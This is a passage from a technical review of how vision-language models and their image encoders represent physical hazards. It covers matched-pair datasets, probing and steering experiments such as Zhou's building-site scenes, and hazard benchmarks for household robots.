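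In the full dataset, 61% of the hazardous pictures are odd, compared with 35% of the harmless ones, so a model could find hazards better than chance by detecting only oddity. The researchers removed this advantage by testing on equal numbers of pictures from the four classes. On such a set, a perfect oddity detector has an F1 of 0.50 for hazard, and a model that always predicts "hazard" has an F1 of 0.67.

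They tested six VLMs with several prompts, including one with four worked examples and one that took the model through hazards and anomalies step by step. The shares of harmless pictures flagged as hazardous are calculated here from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Hazard F1, with examples | Anomaly F1, with examples | Harmless pictures flagged, with examples | Harmless pictures flagged, step by step |
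|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 26% | 63% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 28% | 66% |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.70 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.72 | 19% | too few valid replies |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.72 | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 23% | 40% |

Indukuri and colleagues conclude that VLMs often mistake oddity for danger. That is plausible, but they don't report how many of the false alarms were on odd pictures. Ministral 14B with the step-by-step prompt flagged 66% of the harmless pictures in the balanced set, and half of those harmless pictures are odd. Even if it flagged every odd one, it must also have flagged about a third of the ordinary ones, so oddity can't be the whole explanation for this model. The models also weren't good at reporting oddity, since their anomaly scores are close to the 0.67 that a model would get by always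 answering "yes". Counting false alarms separately for odd and ordinary pictures would test the conclusion directly.

The dataset separates danger from oddity, but it doesn't control for which objects are present. Some of its source images show weapons or natural disasters, and recognising the main subject is enough to label these as hazardous. A probe could therefore do well on the hazard label without using any information about how objects are arranged.

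### Making pairs that differ only in the hazard

Matched pairs solve this problem if both pictures contain the same objects, but some published pairs don't. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) generated 100 pairs, each showing an emergency and a safe scene that resembles it. Three people had to approve every picture, and each pair took more than five rounds of changes on average. One pair shows a person who needs resuscitation and a training session with a mannequin. An encoder that can tell a mannequin from a person could separate these two pictures by object alone.

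The 17 VLMs that Choi and colleagues tested recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies, but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 got the same seven safe scenes wrong. The paper's text gives GPT-4o a false-alarm rate of 38%, but the rate calculated from its published precision of 0.645 and recall of 0.98 is 54%. The four models retested on 25 pairs of real photographs also had high recall and low precision. Indukuri and colleagues got better accuracy on the generated pairs when they asked about hazard and anomaly separately, although their prompt also added definitions.

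How the pairs are made affects how well they match. *SAVeS* (2026) has 60 scenarios covering risks such as heat, electricity and child safety, each with one instruction for a robot, a safe picture and an unsafe one. The two pictures were generated separately, so details unrelated to the hazard can differ. Editing one picture to make the other should keep more of the scene the same, but in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), the image generator also changed areas outside the edited region in 46 of 60 pairs.

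*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,510 pairs of an unsafe picture and a safe edit of it, enough for training as well as testing. "Unsafe" means that a picture violates a content policy, for example on violence or hate, so the dataset is of little use for studying physical hazards, but its method is useful here. GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for removing whatever made a picture unsafe, and Flux Kontext carried it out. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions to check that the right things had changed and nothing else had. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by eye.

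Every edit turned an unsafe picture into a safe one, so a probe trained and tested on these pairs could score well by detecting faint traces of the editing software. To prevent this, a researcher could also edit each unsafe picture without removing the hazard, for example by changing the colour of a curtain.

There is some evidence that probes learn more from the pairs than how to detect traces of editing. Helbling and colleagues fitted linear probes to CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and another encoder using 2 to 32 pictures per class. Adding the edited safe versions to the training set improved the probes' scores on held-out, unedited pictures, where traces of editing couldn't have helped.

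### What similarity shows that a probe doesn't

Helbling and colleagues also used the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5, a VLM, to measure the cosine similarity between the two pictures in each edited pair. For comparison, they matched pictures from the original dataset, each with the most similar picture that had the opposite label. The edited pairs had higher similarity on average. Among the edited pairs, LLaVA 1.5 made more errors on the more similar ones.

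This suggests that the language model fails because it receives nearly the same input twice. But LLaVA 1.5 was almost as accurate on the edited pictures (67.1%) as on the original dataset (67.3%), so greater similarity doesn't always lower accuracy. Small changes are also harder for any viewer to notice, which could explain the link between similarity and errors even if the encoder isn't at fault. The eight VLMs tested were on average 3.3 points less accurate on the edited pictures, less than the roughly 5 points stated in the paper's text.

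The models' most common mistake was to label both pictures in a pair safe, the opposite of the false alarms that Choi and colleagues found. Whether VLMs overestimate or underestimate danger therefore depends on the task and the question.

Similarity and probing answer different questions about a pair. If $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings, scaled to length 1, then

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

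A cosine of 0.98 means a distance of 0.2. The distance measures how much the embedding changed in total. It requires no labels or training, can't overfit, and works for a single pair. If the change is tiny, a later stage of the model could easily miss it.

The cosine similarity between two images' embeddings doesn't show what caused the difference between them. If moving a pan handle also altered the shadows, the shadows may account for most of the distance. A hazard can also be readable when the similarity is high. If turning the handle outward always shifts the embedding by the same small amount in the same direction, a trained probe can find that direction and classify every pair correctly. A probe will fail on new pairs if the shift goes in an unrelated direction for each pair, even when the shifts are large. Only testing a probe on held-out pairs can distinguish these cases, but the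 test doesn't show how prominent the direction is in the embedding.

### A danger score built from captions

With CLIP, a researcher can also build a danger score from text instead of labelled pictures, by writing some captions that describe safety and some that describe danger and measuring which group the picture matches better. If $x$ is the picture's embedding, and $\bar{t}_{\text{safe}}$ and $\bar{t}_{\text{danger}}$ are the average embeddings of the two groups, the score, called the margin, is

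$$m(x) = x \cdot (\bar{t}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{t}_{\text{danger}})$$

This is a weighted sum, like a linear probe, but the weights come from the wording of the captions. Fitting a probe to labels makes its weights separate dangerous pictures from safe ones, at least in training, but the caption weights aren't fitted this way and may not separate them.

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested a score of this kind on a simulated racing car. The four safe captions included "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and the four danger captions included "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The programs driving the car never received the score, so it couldn't affect their driving. The researchers compared the frames just before each collision with collision-free moments from the same run.

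The score began to fall about 20 steps before contact, and it still fell among frames with similar distances and directions to the nearest obstacle. A car often drifts out of position before it hits something, and the view then looks less like the racing scene that all eight captions describe. The score might be falling for that reason rather than because a crash is near.

To find out, the researchers changed the captions and scored the same frames again. The table gives the change in similarity before contact, in standard deviations within a run.

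| Captions | Change before contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | −0.527 | −0.865 to −0.191 |
| Safe captions negated ("is not centered on the track...") | −0.507 | −0.844 to −0.170 |
| Absurd ("the racecar is made of cheese") | −0.363 | −0.732 to +0.004 |
| Unrelated ("a bowl of fruit on a wooden table") | +0.441 | +0.031 to +0.857 |
| Original danger captions | −0.233 | −0.546 to +0.099 |

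Giving the safe captions the opposite meaning made almost no difference, but changing their subject reversed the effect. The danger captions did not match better as a crash approached, although they should have.

The safe and danger captions were also very similar. The two groups' averages had a cosine similarity of 0.962, an angle of about 16 degrees, and a safe caption was as similar to a typical danger caption as to another safe one. The researchers therefore tried a score that didn't contrast the groups, the picture's similarity to the average of all eight captions. Over nine driving programs, this score fell by 0.422 before contact, 73% as much as the margin, which fell by 0.580. A separate score that can't distinguish safe from danger captions therefore showed most of the same effect. The 73% isn't a share of the margin's fall, because the margin subtracts one group from the other,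 which cancels whatever all eight captions have in common.

The wording still had some effect. There are 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, and only two gave larger falls than the original division. Both mixed safe and danger captions.

Distance to the nearest obstacle provided another control. A hazard detector should react most strongly when an obstacle is near, but the margin-based confidence score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far and by only 0.34 when it was close. Tetteh and Fleming didn't formally test this difference, and the estimate for close obstacles is uncertain. Pixel variance and edge density, which can be measured without an encoder, also fell before contact, by roughly half and two thirds as much as the margin, respectively.

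The effect also depended on the camera view. In the racing task, it appeared only from the driver's view, but in another simulated task it appeared only from overhead. A score checked from one view may therefore fail from another.

Tetteh and Fleming also used the confidence score to scale a bonus while training driving programs in a different simulator. The catastrophe rate was 28.1% without the bonus and 19.2% with it. However, it was 17.6% when they replaced the score with a constant, so the improvement was not evidence that the score detected hazards.

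These results apply to one set of captions and one small CLIP. In a larger CLIP, the same captions were further apart, and the similarity to the danger captions did rise before contact. The researchers didn't repeat the caption controls on that model, so it is unclear whether the model was responding to the hazard.

An encoder can score badly at matching captions to pictures even when its embeddings contain the information needed to choose correctly. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) showed CLIP computer-generated scenes with two objects and had it choose between a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the wrong caption would be "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time. Linear probes on the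 same picture embeddings identified the attribute of a given object with 95% to 99% accuracy, on combinations they hadn't been trained on. This result might not hold for relations such as "too close to", since Koishigarina and colleagues tested only attributes.

### Designing a scene-level probe

A researcher who wants to probe for the pan-handle hazard should begin with a written definition and have several people label each picture. Four kinds of picture are needed to separate danger from oddity:

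| | Ordinary | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A pan on a stove with its handle turned inward | A cold, empty pan on a bookshelf |
| Hazardous | The same pan with its handle over the edge | A pan of hot oil on a bookshelf |

Each hazardous picture then needs a harmless partner that shows the same objects and is equally odd. For the hot oil on the bookshelf, this could be the same pan and oil after cooling, but only if something visible, such as smoke from the hot oil, distinguishes the two pictures. Otherwise, neither the encoder nor a person could do better than guess.

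All versions of a scene, including both pictures in a matched pair, have to stay on the same side of the split between training and testing, as they did for Zhou's pairs of construction scenes. Putting photographs of one concept on both sides makes a score too high, but doing the same with matched pairs can make it too low. A probe trained on the safe version of a kitchen may recognise that kitchen in the test set and call the hazardous version safe. If the dataset contains several hazardous versions of each kitchen, recognising the kitchen could raise the score instead.

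The simplest score is the share of held-out pairs in which the probe gives the hazardous picture the higher sum. If $x_h$ and $x_s$ are the embeddings of the hazardous and safe pictures, the probe gets the pair right when

$$w \cdot (x_h - x_s) > 0$$

Anything that contributes equally to both embeddings, such as the general look of the kitchen, cancels out. A probe that detects only objects or only oddity should score about 50%. The standard error at chance is 6.5 points with 60 pairs and 1.3 points with 1,510 pairs, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence if it came from only 60 pairs.

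A probe can rank every pair correctly and still raise an alarm on both pictures, so the researcher should also count how often it flags one picture, both or neither. *ICAT* (2026) shows how to test such counts, using models that generate video. Its researchers wrote risky scenarios and safe counterparts that differed in one condition, such as whether food going into hot oil was frozen or thawed and dried. For Google's Veo 3.1, 68 pairs were usable. A hazard appeared only in the risky version of 15 pairs and only in the safe version of one. The other 52 pairs had the same result in both versions, so they provide no evidence of a difference. If the condition had no effect, the 16 informative pairs would split at least this unevenly with probability

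$$\frac{2\,(1+16)}{2^{16}} \approx 0.0005$$

The oddity control uses only the harmless pictures. If the probe flags the pan on the bookshelf much more often than the pan with its handle turned inward, it is at least partly detecting oddity. An untrained encoder and simple pixel statistics are also worth testing on the same pairs, because moving an object always changes some pixels.

Researchers should test a caption score by negating the captions, replacing them with absurd and unrelated ones, and averaging them all without any contrast. A good score should reverse when the captions' meaning is reversed, and lose its effect when the contrast is removed. Running the caption score and a trained probe on the same pairs would also help locate a failure. If the probe succeeds where the captions fail, the problem is in the captions or in how the model matches them to pictures. If both fail, the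 encoder may not represent the hazard linearly, or the probe may have had too few pairs to learn from.

Household hazards are easier to photograph in matched pairs than emergencies or construction accidents. Anyone with a tripod can photograph a cold pan, turn its handle and photograph it again in a few seconds, and the images will have no editing traces that a probe could pick up.

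## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe may rank every pair of pan photographs correctly while a VLM built on the same encoder labels both pans dangerous. A researcher can look for where such a model goes wrong by fitting probes to the image encoder, the projector and every layer of the language model, then comparing their predictions with the model's answers to the same question about the same pictures. If a probe does better than the model, the researcher changes the model's internal state where that probe succeeds and checks whether the model's answer changes.

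Zhou carried out all of these steps on the 355 pairs of building-site scenes, using two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B.

### Probing each stage

To make a pair, Zhou cut one worker out of a photograph, erased everyone from the scene, and pasted the worker into two copies of the empty scene, near the excavator in one and far from it in the other. The worker is at about the same height in both images, so a probe can't use height to infer distance. Zhou measured distance in excavator sizes, dividing the gap between the centres of the worker and the excavator by the square root of the excavator's area in the image. The median distance was 0.79 for near scenes and 2.23 for far ones.

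Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed a visual check, mostly because the worker was too small to recognise. Zhou pasted larger workers into the rejected scenes, and 271 of the new pairs passed. That makes 351, so four of the 355 pairs are unaccounted for.

Each probe was a logistic regression on the average of a layer's vectors. Zhou scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen near scene a higher score than a randomly chosen far one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Qwen, probes for whether a picture contains a worker passed 0.95 by about the eighth of the encoder's 32 layers, and probes for the excavator reached 0.999. The AUROC for telling near from far rose to only about 0.70 in the encoder, then kept rising in the language model to 0.82 at layer 21 of 28. In InternVL, the best probe reached 0.91.

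The language model can compare the worker's position with the machine's and store the result in a form that a weighted sum can read. A researcher who probed only the encoder would have concluded that Qwen barely represents the distance. Object names were also easier to read from the language model than from the encoder in two of the colour study's VLMs.

Theodoridis and colleagues sort the errors of small VLMs on their simulated traffic scenes into two kinds. A failure is perceptual if the information isn't linearly encoded by the last layer, and cognitive if it is but the model still answers wrongly. An object's presence was easy to decode and its orientation was not, so a wrong answer about whether a pedestrian is there is usually a cognitive failure, while a wrong answer about which way a car faces is more likely to be perceptual. But even presence became harder to decode as the object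 got farther away, so the model could get the same question about a pedestrian wrong for different reasons at different distances.

A failure can be mislabeled as perceptual if the probe misses information that is present. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well VLMs judge the slant of textured surfaces. Probes on the first patch vectors accounted for 3% of the variation in slant, but after one transformer layer they accounted for 99%. Probing only the patch vectors could have suggested that the slant information was missing, when it was there in a form the probes couldn't read.

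### Comparing the answers with the probe

Zhou asked both models whether the visible worker was inside the excavator's operating zone, or close enough to be at risk, and required a one-word answer, HAZARD or SAFE. The hazard score is the log-odds of HAZARD over SAFE, so the model answers HAZARD when the score is above zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of near scenes that the model labels HAZARD and the share of far scenes that it labels SAFE.

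| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the near/far probe | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the model's hazard score | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy of the probe | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy of the model's answers | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Pairs where the near scene has the higher hazard score | 79% | 73% |
| Near scenes called hazardous | 85% | 100% |
| Far scenes called hazardous | 74% | 100% |

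Both models' scores usually move in the right direction when the worker moves, but rarely enough to change the answer. Qwen got both pictures right in 47 of the 355 pairs and answered HAZARD to both in 253. Even in the farthest quarter of far scenes, where the worker was at least 3.5 excavator sizes from the machine, it answered HAZARD 66% of the time.

Other researchers have found similar gaps on tasks unrelated to danger. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that probes on the encoders of two small VLMs solved tasks such as counting line intersections with at least 99.47% accuracy, although VLMs often fail them. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs with direct readouts of their own encoders on six visual tasks. In one, the model had to pick which of four labelled points in a picture matched a reference point. The VLMs often scored near chance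 even though their encoders had the right representations.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Probes at every layer of the VLM were about as accurate as the encoder, so the model wasn't losing the visual information. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret what it receives.

These comparisons can exaggerate the gap between probe and model, because the probe often has an easier task. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured this advantage by marking a random squiggle in one picture and asking the model which of four squiggles in a second picture matched it. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, while a direct comparison of its internal vectors at the squiggles' locations was always right. But that comparison was given the locations, which the model had to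 find. A probe restricted to the position where the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time, so the restriction removed 36 of the 59 points between the model and the best readout. Correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters reduced the remaining gap only from 23 points to 21.

Training gives the probe another advantage. Zhou fitted each near/far probe on four fifths of the labelled scenes, while the VLM had no examples and had to work out from the prompt where the danger zone begins. In the slant study, VLMs did reasonably well after training on the task, so part of a gap between probe and VLM may come from the VLM's unfamiliarity with the task.

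### Does a blur change the answer?

The probe and the model also need to answer the same question. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured how much the model's output changed. If $f(x)$ gives the probabilities for the next word with the clean picture and $f(x_\sigma)$ gives them with the blurred one, the measure is

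$$\text{VSI} = \sum_t f_t(x) \log \frac{f_t(x)}{f_t(x_\sigma)}$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next words. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of the cases scored below 0.05, which Zhang counts as insensitive. On 83 such cases, linear probes on the models' own encoders could tell blurred from clean pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, yet the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of them.

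Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the blur but the language model often doesn't use that information. However, a probe can detect a blur without any information about the answer. A blurred dog may still be recognisable, for example, so the answer to whether there is a dog in the picture should stay the same. On one benchmark of this kind, Qwen3-VL was right in 89.5% of its least sensitive cases.

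The threshold also counts some real changes as insensitivity. If a blur lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% and raises "no" to match, the VSI with natural logarithms is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037$$

Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But random guessing would be right half the time and still produce a gap of about 0.39 to 0.48. The 83 cases were also ones where Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed, which guaranteed a low rate of changed answers for that model.

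The study's control is more informative. In cases where the output was sensitive to the blur, the same models changed their answers much more often, so their language models can respond to local visual detail. To test whether a model uses a danger signal in this way, a researcher should remove something that changes the correct answer, such as the part of the handle that sticks out over the edge of the stove.

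### A fixed offset and a small shift

Zhou explains the false alarms by splitting the hazard score into parts:

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is 0 for a far scene and 1 for a near one. The offset $b$ is the average score of the far scenes, the shift $\Delta$ is the average increase when the worker moves close, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever else makes one picture score higher than another.

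For Qwen, $b = 0.68$ and $\Delta = 0.62$. An average far scene therefore scores 0.68, which is a 66% probability of HAZARD, and an average near scene scores 1.30, or 79%. Moving the worker from far to near raises the probability, but it is above 50% in both scenes.

If something about a site lowers both scores by 1.0, the far scene scores −0.32 and the near scene 0.30, so Qwen gets both right. If it lowers both by 1.5, they score −0.82 and −0.20, and Qwen misses the real hazard. When both pictures in a pair have the same $\varepsilon$, Qwen can get the pair right only if $\varepsilon$ is between −1.30 and −0.68. For InternVL, $b$ is 8.03 and $\Delta$ is 1.03, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be between −9.06 and −8.03, and no pair came close to that range.

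Zhou divides $b$ by $\Delta$ to compare the models. The ratio is 1.1 for Qwen and 7.8 for InternVL, although InternVL's probe reads the distance better. A model can therefore encode a relation more clearly and still make worse decisions about it.

The offset can't explain why Qwen's probe has an AUROC of 0.82 and its hazard score only 0.68, because adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged. The difference probably arises because the shift is small compared with the variation between sites. A higher threshold for HAZARD would correct for the offset, but even the best possible threshold gave Qwen a balanced accuracy of only 0.65.

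### Taking the worker away

The offset could come from the building site and the prompt, or from seeing a worker and an excavator together. Zhou tested this by scoring the same 355 scenes with the worker erased, so that the correct answer was always SAFE.

| | No worker | Worker far | Worker near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average score | −0.79 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Qwen, called hazardous | 11% | 76% | 85% |
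| InternVL, average score | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |
| InternVL, called hazardous | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving the worker close raised it by another 0.62. The first effect is 2.4 times as large as the second for Qwen and 3.2 times as large for InternVL. Zhou concludes that the presence of both a worker and an excavator overrides the evidence about distance.

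This fits Qwen better than InternVL, which reported a hazard in every scene without a worker. InternVL also reported a hazard in 92% of ordinary photographs that showed only an excavator and 52% of those that showed only a worker. Zhou acknowledges that an excavator and the wording of the prompt are enough to make InternVL report a hazard.

Only the scenes with a worker contain a pasted cutout, so the pasting itself may explain part of the difference. Zhou argues that editing can't explain it because all three versions went through the same process, but the version without a worker skipped the pasting step. Pasting a traffic cone or a wheelbarrow into the same spot would show how much of the 1.48 is due to the worker.

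Zhou's unedited photographs don't support the claim that a worker's presence matters more than the worker's distance. Qwen judged 34% of the photographs with only an excavator to be hazardous, 48% of those with a distant worker and 98% of those with a nearby worker. The rate was therefore 14 points higher with a distant worker than with none, and another 50 points higher with a nearby one. There were only 50 photographs of each kind, and the groups may differ in other ways.

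On a second set of 140 ordinary photographs, each showing both a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 real violations and 62 of the 70 safe scenes, so editing alone doesn't explain the false alarms. But the near/far probe fitted on the edited pairs scored an AUROC of only 0.52 on these photographs. The probe may have learned something specific to one upright, neatly pasted worker, or the ordinary scenes may be too varied for it. The evidence that Qwen encodes the distance but doesn't use it therefore comes from the edited scenes.

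### Patching, ablation and steering

Comparing a model's answers with probe results can show a gap but not its cause, so researchers also intervene while the model is running. In patching, they copy an internal state from the run on one picture into the run on another. In ablation, they remove a component or replace its output with an average. In steering, they add a chosen direction to an internal state or subtract it.

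Zhou used patching to find where the difference between near and far scenes reaches the answer. The gap $G$ is the average near score minus the average far score. Swapping everything that makes the two scores differ would turn the gap into $-G$, a change of $-2G$. Swapping the vectors at the last position of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer, changed the gap by −1.15 at layer 26, about twice its original size. So by that layer, the vector at this position carries the whole difference.

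This swap can't show where the false alarms come from, because the near and far scenes have the same offset. A better way to look for the source would be to swap states between a far scene and the same scene without a worker.

Replacing states can also show that a model depends on particular parts of a picture. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. At every position where a probe had beaten chance, they replaced the vector with an uninformative average. They then compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of random positions. At a late encoder layer, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy more than the random one did, by 56 points for the shape of a node and 33 points for the colour of an arrow.

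The model needs those positions, but this doesn't show that it uses the direction the probe found. Replacing a whole vector removes information about a shape's colour, location and edges along with its name. A narrower test would remove only the part of the vector that the probe reads.

Zhou's attempts to remove the false alarms were narrower and mostly failed. A probe could distinguish Qwen's false alarms from its correct answers on far scenes with an AUROC of 0.80, but steering against the probe's direction cleared only about one more far scene out of 330. Switching off a group of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions, raised the share of far scenes cleared by 15 percentage points but lowered the share of near scenes flagged by 10, and raising the threshold for flagging a scene would have worked as well. Switching off heads chosen by a more careful search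 made the false alarms slightly worse, and none of 101 tests on individual neurons met Zhou's criteria.

### The correction that worked for Qwen

Steering improved the balance between misses and false alarms only when Zhou used the near/far probe to decide when to steer. In that version, Zhou subtracted a direction associated with high hazard scores only if the probe gave the picture less than a 25% probability of being a near scene.

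| Qwen | Near scenes flagged | Far scenes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86% | 22% |
| Higher threshold | 78% | 36% |
| Steering every picture | 57% | 70% |
| Steering when the probe says "far" | 78% | 58% |

Zhou's abstract reports an improvement from 0.36 to 0.58 over the higher threshold, which misses as many near scenes as the corrected model. Across 355 far scenes, the corrected model raises about 78 fewer false alarms. The uncorrected model cleared only 22% of far scenes, but it also missed fewer real hazards.

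This result shows that the probe extracts useful information that Qwen's answer lacks. Zhou takes it as support for the view that the model has the evidence but gives it too little weight. But the probe is an outside classifier trained on the correct labels, so any correction based on its output should help. The improvement therefore doesn't show that Qwen itself could use the distance to answer. Ignoring Qwen's answer and using the probe alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.75 instead of 0.68.

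The correction didn't change any of InternVL's answers because the steering was too weak to overcome an offset of eight. It probably wouldn't help Qwen much on ordinary photographs either, because the accuracy of the probe that controls the correction is close to chance on them.

### Why a failed intervention proves little

If a VLM still calls a knife dangerous after a researcher removes the danger direction, the model may never have used that direction. It may also hold a second copy of the information, or the edit may have come at a layer after the information had already moved elsewhere in the model. A steering edit can also be too small to have a visible effect, as in InternVL. And if the model was guessing before the edit, its accuracy has no room to fall. On Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams, for example, the model chose between two possible arrow directions with only 54% accuracy.

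*Seen but Unsaid* shows how an intervention's failure to change accuracy can be misleading. The paper removed the three directions that its probe used to read the matching answer, and in another test amplified them. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, both on squiggles and when the task was to match points between photographs of the same surface. Qwen3-VL-8B matched the points in photographs correctly 77% of the time, so it must have been using some information about the match, but it didn't depend on the directions that the probe had found.

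Editing other directions at the same layer did change the model's output. Adding the direction for an answer letter the model hadn't chosen switched its answer to that letter in 10% to 19% of the photograph questions, compared with at most 1.8% for random directions. Without this test, the failed edit could have meant only that no edit at that layer affects the output.

In the same study, Zhang also found an intervention that worked, but only by going beyond editing the probe's directions. Zhang identified 32 attention heads that carry information from the first picture to the second. Blocking that connection lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles by about 15 points, nearly to chance.

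A better way of choosing the direction might also succeed where an ordinary probe fails. A probe's weights separate labelled examples, but nothing in the fitting requires them to match the model's own calculation. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, instead take the direction from the language model itself. They ask it a question about a few pictures, calculate how a small change in the visual vectors would change its answer, and average the results. The score for an answer $t$ is then

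$$z_t = w_t^\top J (\hat{v} - \hat{v}_0)$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the average visual vector of the object, $\hat{v}_0$ is the average over the pictures used for estimation, $J$ describes how the language model's output responds to small changes in the visual vectors, and $w_t$ turns that output into a score for $t$.

With 16 examples, this method identified colours correctly 72.5% of the time in a four-way choice, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary trained probe. For object names, the trained probe did better, at 86.8% to 78.7%. But even when a trained probe reads a property more accurately, its direction may not be the one that affects the model's answer. De Senneville and colleagues report that their directions also beat earlier methods at steering, using 256 times fewer training images. For danger, the question could be "Is this object dangerous?", and the resulting direction could be compared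 with that of a probe fitted on the McRae×THINGS labels.

When an intervention fails, researchers can fairly reply that a better probe or another site might work. But they can say this after any failure, so they can defend a weak claim indefinitely. The reply becomes less convincing when they have tried several layers, used edits large enough to change other answers, and found no more effect than random edits produce. Anyone who still believes the model uses the information should then say where, and what edit would change the answer.

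A successful intervention shows that the edited state can affect the model's answer, but the model may not rely on that state in ordinary use. A large edit can push the model into a state that no real picture would produce, and an edit can also activate a path that is normally inactive. To reduce this risk, researchers can copy edits from real pictures, keep them within the normal range and compare them with random edits of the same size.

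### When the language model supplies the property

A VLM can also answer correctly about a property that a probe can't read from its encoder. If the encoder represents each concept with a direction unrelated to the others, a danger probe can only guess about concepts it wasn't trained on. But if the projector passes on enough information for the language model to identify a grenade, the language model can use what it learned from text to answer that grenades are dangerous.

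Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested this kind of transfer with broad categories such as "bird". They joined DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, to small Qwen3 language models, and trained only the projector between them. The training questions, such as "Is there a crow in this image?", covered 1,216 kinds of object from THINGS. In the strictest version, training never paired a picture of a bird with the word "bird" as the right answer. The researchers then asked the models whether new pictures of crows and parrots contained a bird.

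The models did better than chance, while versions with randomly initialised language models stayed close to chance, so the link between crows and birds must have come largely from the language model's training on text. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP, which was trained with captions, made no significant difference.

But the transfer didn't work like a simple lookup. When Xu and colleagues trained the projector with kayaks labelled "crows" and hummus labelled "cardinals", the models no longer generalised to "bird". When they swapped labels only among birds, so that penguins became "crows", performance hardly changed. The models also did better on categories whose members look alike, but a language model's knowledge of a category in text had no significant effect on how well it generalised to pictures.

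These results leave it uncertain whether danger would transfer as well, because grenades and poisonous mushrooms look nothing alike, whereas crows and parrots share wings and beaks. Xu and colleagues tested category names rather than properties. To test danger in a similar way, an experiment would have to leave every question about danger out of the projector's training, then ask about danger in new pictures.

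The language model may also fail to retrieve facts it has learned. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues) reports that many VLMs recall facts less well than the language models they were built from. It argues that a VLM must first form a representation of the pictured object and then recall facts about it. To check this for danger, a researcher can ask the VLM to name the object, ask whether the pictured object is dangerous, and ask the same question in text with the object's name. If the model names a grenade correctly and calls grenades dangerous in text but calls the pictured one safe, the problem is in connecting the two steps.

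This route works only for dangers that follow from what an object is. To judge whether the pan on the stove is dangerous, the language model still needs the handle's direction from the encoder.

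## Whether recognising a hazard predicts safe action

A household robot's model might answer correctly that a pan handle over the edge of the stove is dangerous, then leave the handle there when someone asks it to fetch the salt. Several studies compare models' answers about hazards with their actions. These studies measure recognition by asking the model, not by probing it, so they cover only the step from answer to action. A model can also fail to use information when it answers, as when Zhou's models encoded a worker's distance but still gave the wrong answer.

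### Asking and acting in the same kitchens

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested hazard recognition and safe action on the same scenes, using a simulator with 30 kitchens. In each task, the robot has to move, stack, wash, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. The paper added six kinds of hazard to these tasks: a metal or flammable object in the microwave; a phone, book or paper roll in the sink; a burner left on; an open cabinet; an open fridge; and an object on a dirty floor.

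In the question-answering test, the model acts as a safety judge. It receives the robot's view, goal and actions so far, and must say whether there is a hazard and, if so, what it is. A "yes" counts only if a separate language model finds that the description matches the hazard in the scene.

In the acting test, another copy of the model gets the same information and chooses the robot's next action, such as opening a door or picking something up. The model succeeds if it picks the one action that corrects the hazard. The researchers supply the correct history at every step, so the model always reaches the hazard, even if it would have made a mistake earlier.

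The models can also receive a text description of the objects in view, which makes the hazards much easier to find. The table gives the scores with these descriptions, averaged over the six hazards. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Hazards recognised (%) | Hazards corrected (%) | Agreement (%) | Share of recognised hazards corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.8 | 1.5 | 71.0 | 4% |
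| Gemma 3 12B | 40.6 | 4.8 | 62.6 | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0 | 7.0 | 64.2 | 15% |
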